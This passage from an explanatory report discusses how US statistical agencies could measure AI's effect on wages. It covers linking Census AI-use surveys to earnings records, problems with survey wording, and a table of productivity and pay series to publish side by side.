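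The government already collects much of the data that could show whether AI gains reach pay, but in separate places. Goldschlag's *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* makes eleven proposals for improving the data, mostly by extending existing surveys and records.

The most useful step for this question is to link the Census Bureau's surveys of AI use to its database of employers and employees, which draws on state unemployment insurance records of millions of workers' earnings. Researchers could then follow the same people before and after their employer adopted AI, including those who left for another job or stopped appearing in the records. That would include workers like the two $20 workers in the example above, whom an hourly average leaves out.

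The records don't contain occupations, so Goldschlag proposes adding them from tax returns or through the states. Washington State already requires employers to report them. Most states don't collect hours, so a fall in someone's quarterly earnings could mean a lower wage or fewer hours. To measure pass-through fully, the Census Bureau would also need to add each firm's revenue and its spending on materials and software.

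Surveys of AI use also have measurement problems. In November 2025 the Census Bureau changed a question in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to ask about AI in "any business function" instead of "the production of goods and services", and the reported share of firms using AI jumped from 10 to 17 percent. Goldschlag found estimates for 2025 ranging from 9 to 78 percent of businesses, though the highest includes robotics and self-driving vehicles.

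The wording of the question can change the estimated effect of AI on pay. Suppose that 10 percent of firms use AI in production and have raised pay by 3 percent because of it. Another 7 percent use it only for office tasks such as drafting emails, and their pay hasn't changed. The average pay increase among AI users is 3 percent under the narrow question and about 1.8 percent under the broad one, though the firms are the same. Both questions are defensible, but a researcher who compares years before and after the wording changed would be comparing different groups of firms. The Census Bureau could ask some firms both questions for a year or two so that researchers can join the two series.

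Goldschlag also wants the Annual Business Survey, a larger and more detailed Census survey, to include questions about AI every year. It has included them only occasionally, and its results take about two years to come out. AI companies could help by sharing records of which businesses buy their services, under the same privacy rules that protect other government statistics. Purchase records would avoid the wording problem and could show how heavily a business uses AI, which matters more as agents take over longer tasks.

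Another proposal, which a bipartisan group of senators has also supported, is to ask employers how many people they hired or laid off because of AI. The answers would be quick to collect but hard to trust. Brookings notes that a chief executive can take more pride in blaming AI for layoffs than in admitting to overhiring after the pandemic. Goldschlag expects the answers to get worse over time, because a company that has used AI for years can no longer tell what would have happened without it.

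Most current studies use exposure scores in place of data on actual use, but Brookings points out that several clerical occupations rank high on what AI could do and low on how much workers use it. Pay in those occupations is therefore weak evidence so far of how AI affects pay. Even with better data, studies would still need careful comparisons. Goldschlag describes one study in which remote-work policies predicted the fall in hiring of young workers more reliably than AI did.

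The AI DATA Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would expand federal data collection on AI and require an annual report on its effects on the labor force. CSIS supports better measurement and warns that the federal statistical system is deteriorating.

### Series to publish side by side

Comparing one productivity line with one pay line is not enough to settle every question in this dispute. A small set of series that start in the same quarter and use the same consumer price index would let readers see how each choice of measure affects the result.

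| Series | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| Net output per hour for the whole economy, in consumer prices | It shows how much an hour of work could add to living standards after companies replace worn-out equipment, including AI chips. |
| Average hourly compensation, in consumer prices | Compared with net output per hour, it shows whether workers as a group kept their share. |
| Median hourly compensation, and the average for production and nonsupervisory workers, both in consumer prices | They show whether typical workers gained. They come from different surveys, so an error in one needn't affect the other. |
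| Output prices divided by consumer prices | It shows whether the things workers buy are getting more expensive relative to the things they make. |
| Labor share of net output, excluding production taxes | It needs no price index, and neither tariffs nor short-lived hardware can lower it by themselves. |
| Total compensation per person aged 25 to 54, in consumer prices | It falls when people lose their jobs, even if average hourly pay rises. The age limits keep retirement from affecting it much. |
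| Hourly compensation for a fixed mix of jobs, in consumer prices | It separates raises from changes in who has a job. |

Statisticians could produce most of these from data they already have. The series for net output per hour relies on productivity data that the Bureau of Labor Statistics doesn't routinely publish, and the Economic Policy Institute (EPI) lists the data as unpublished in its chart notes. If the Bureau published the data every quarter, anyone could check EPI's line or build a different one.

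Once the Census Bureau has linked AI use to earnings records, it could also report pay growth at firms that use AI and at similar firms that don't. It should count everyone who worked at those firms before the firms adopted AI, wherever they work now, so that layoffs of lower-paid workers don't show up as pay growth.
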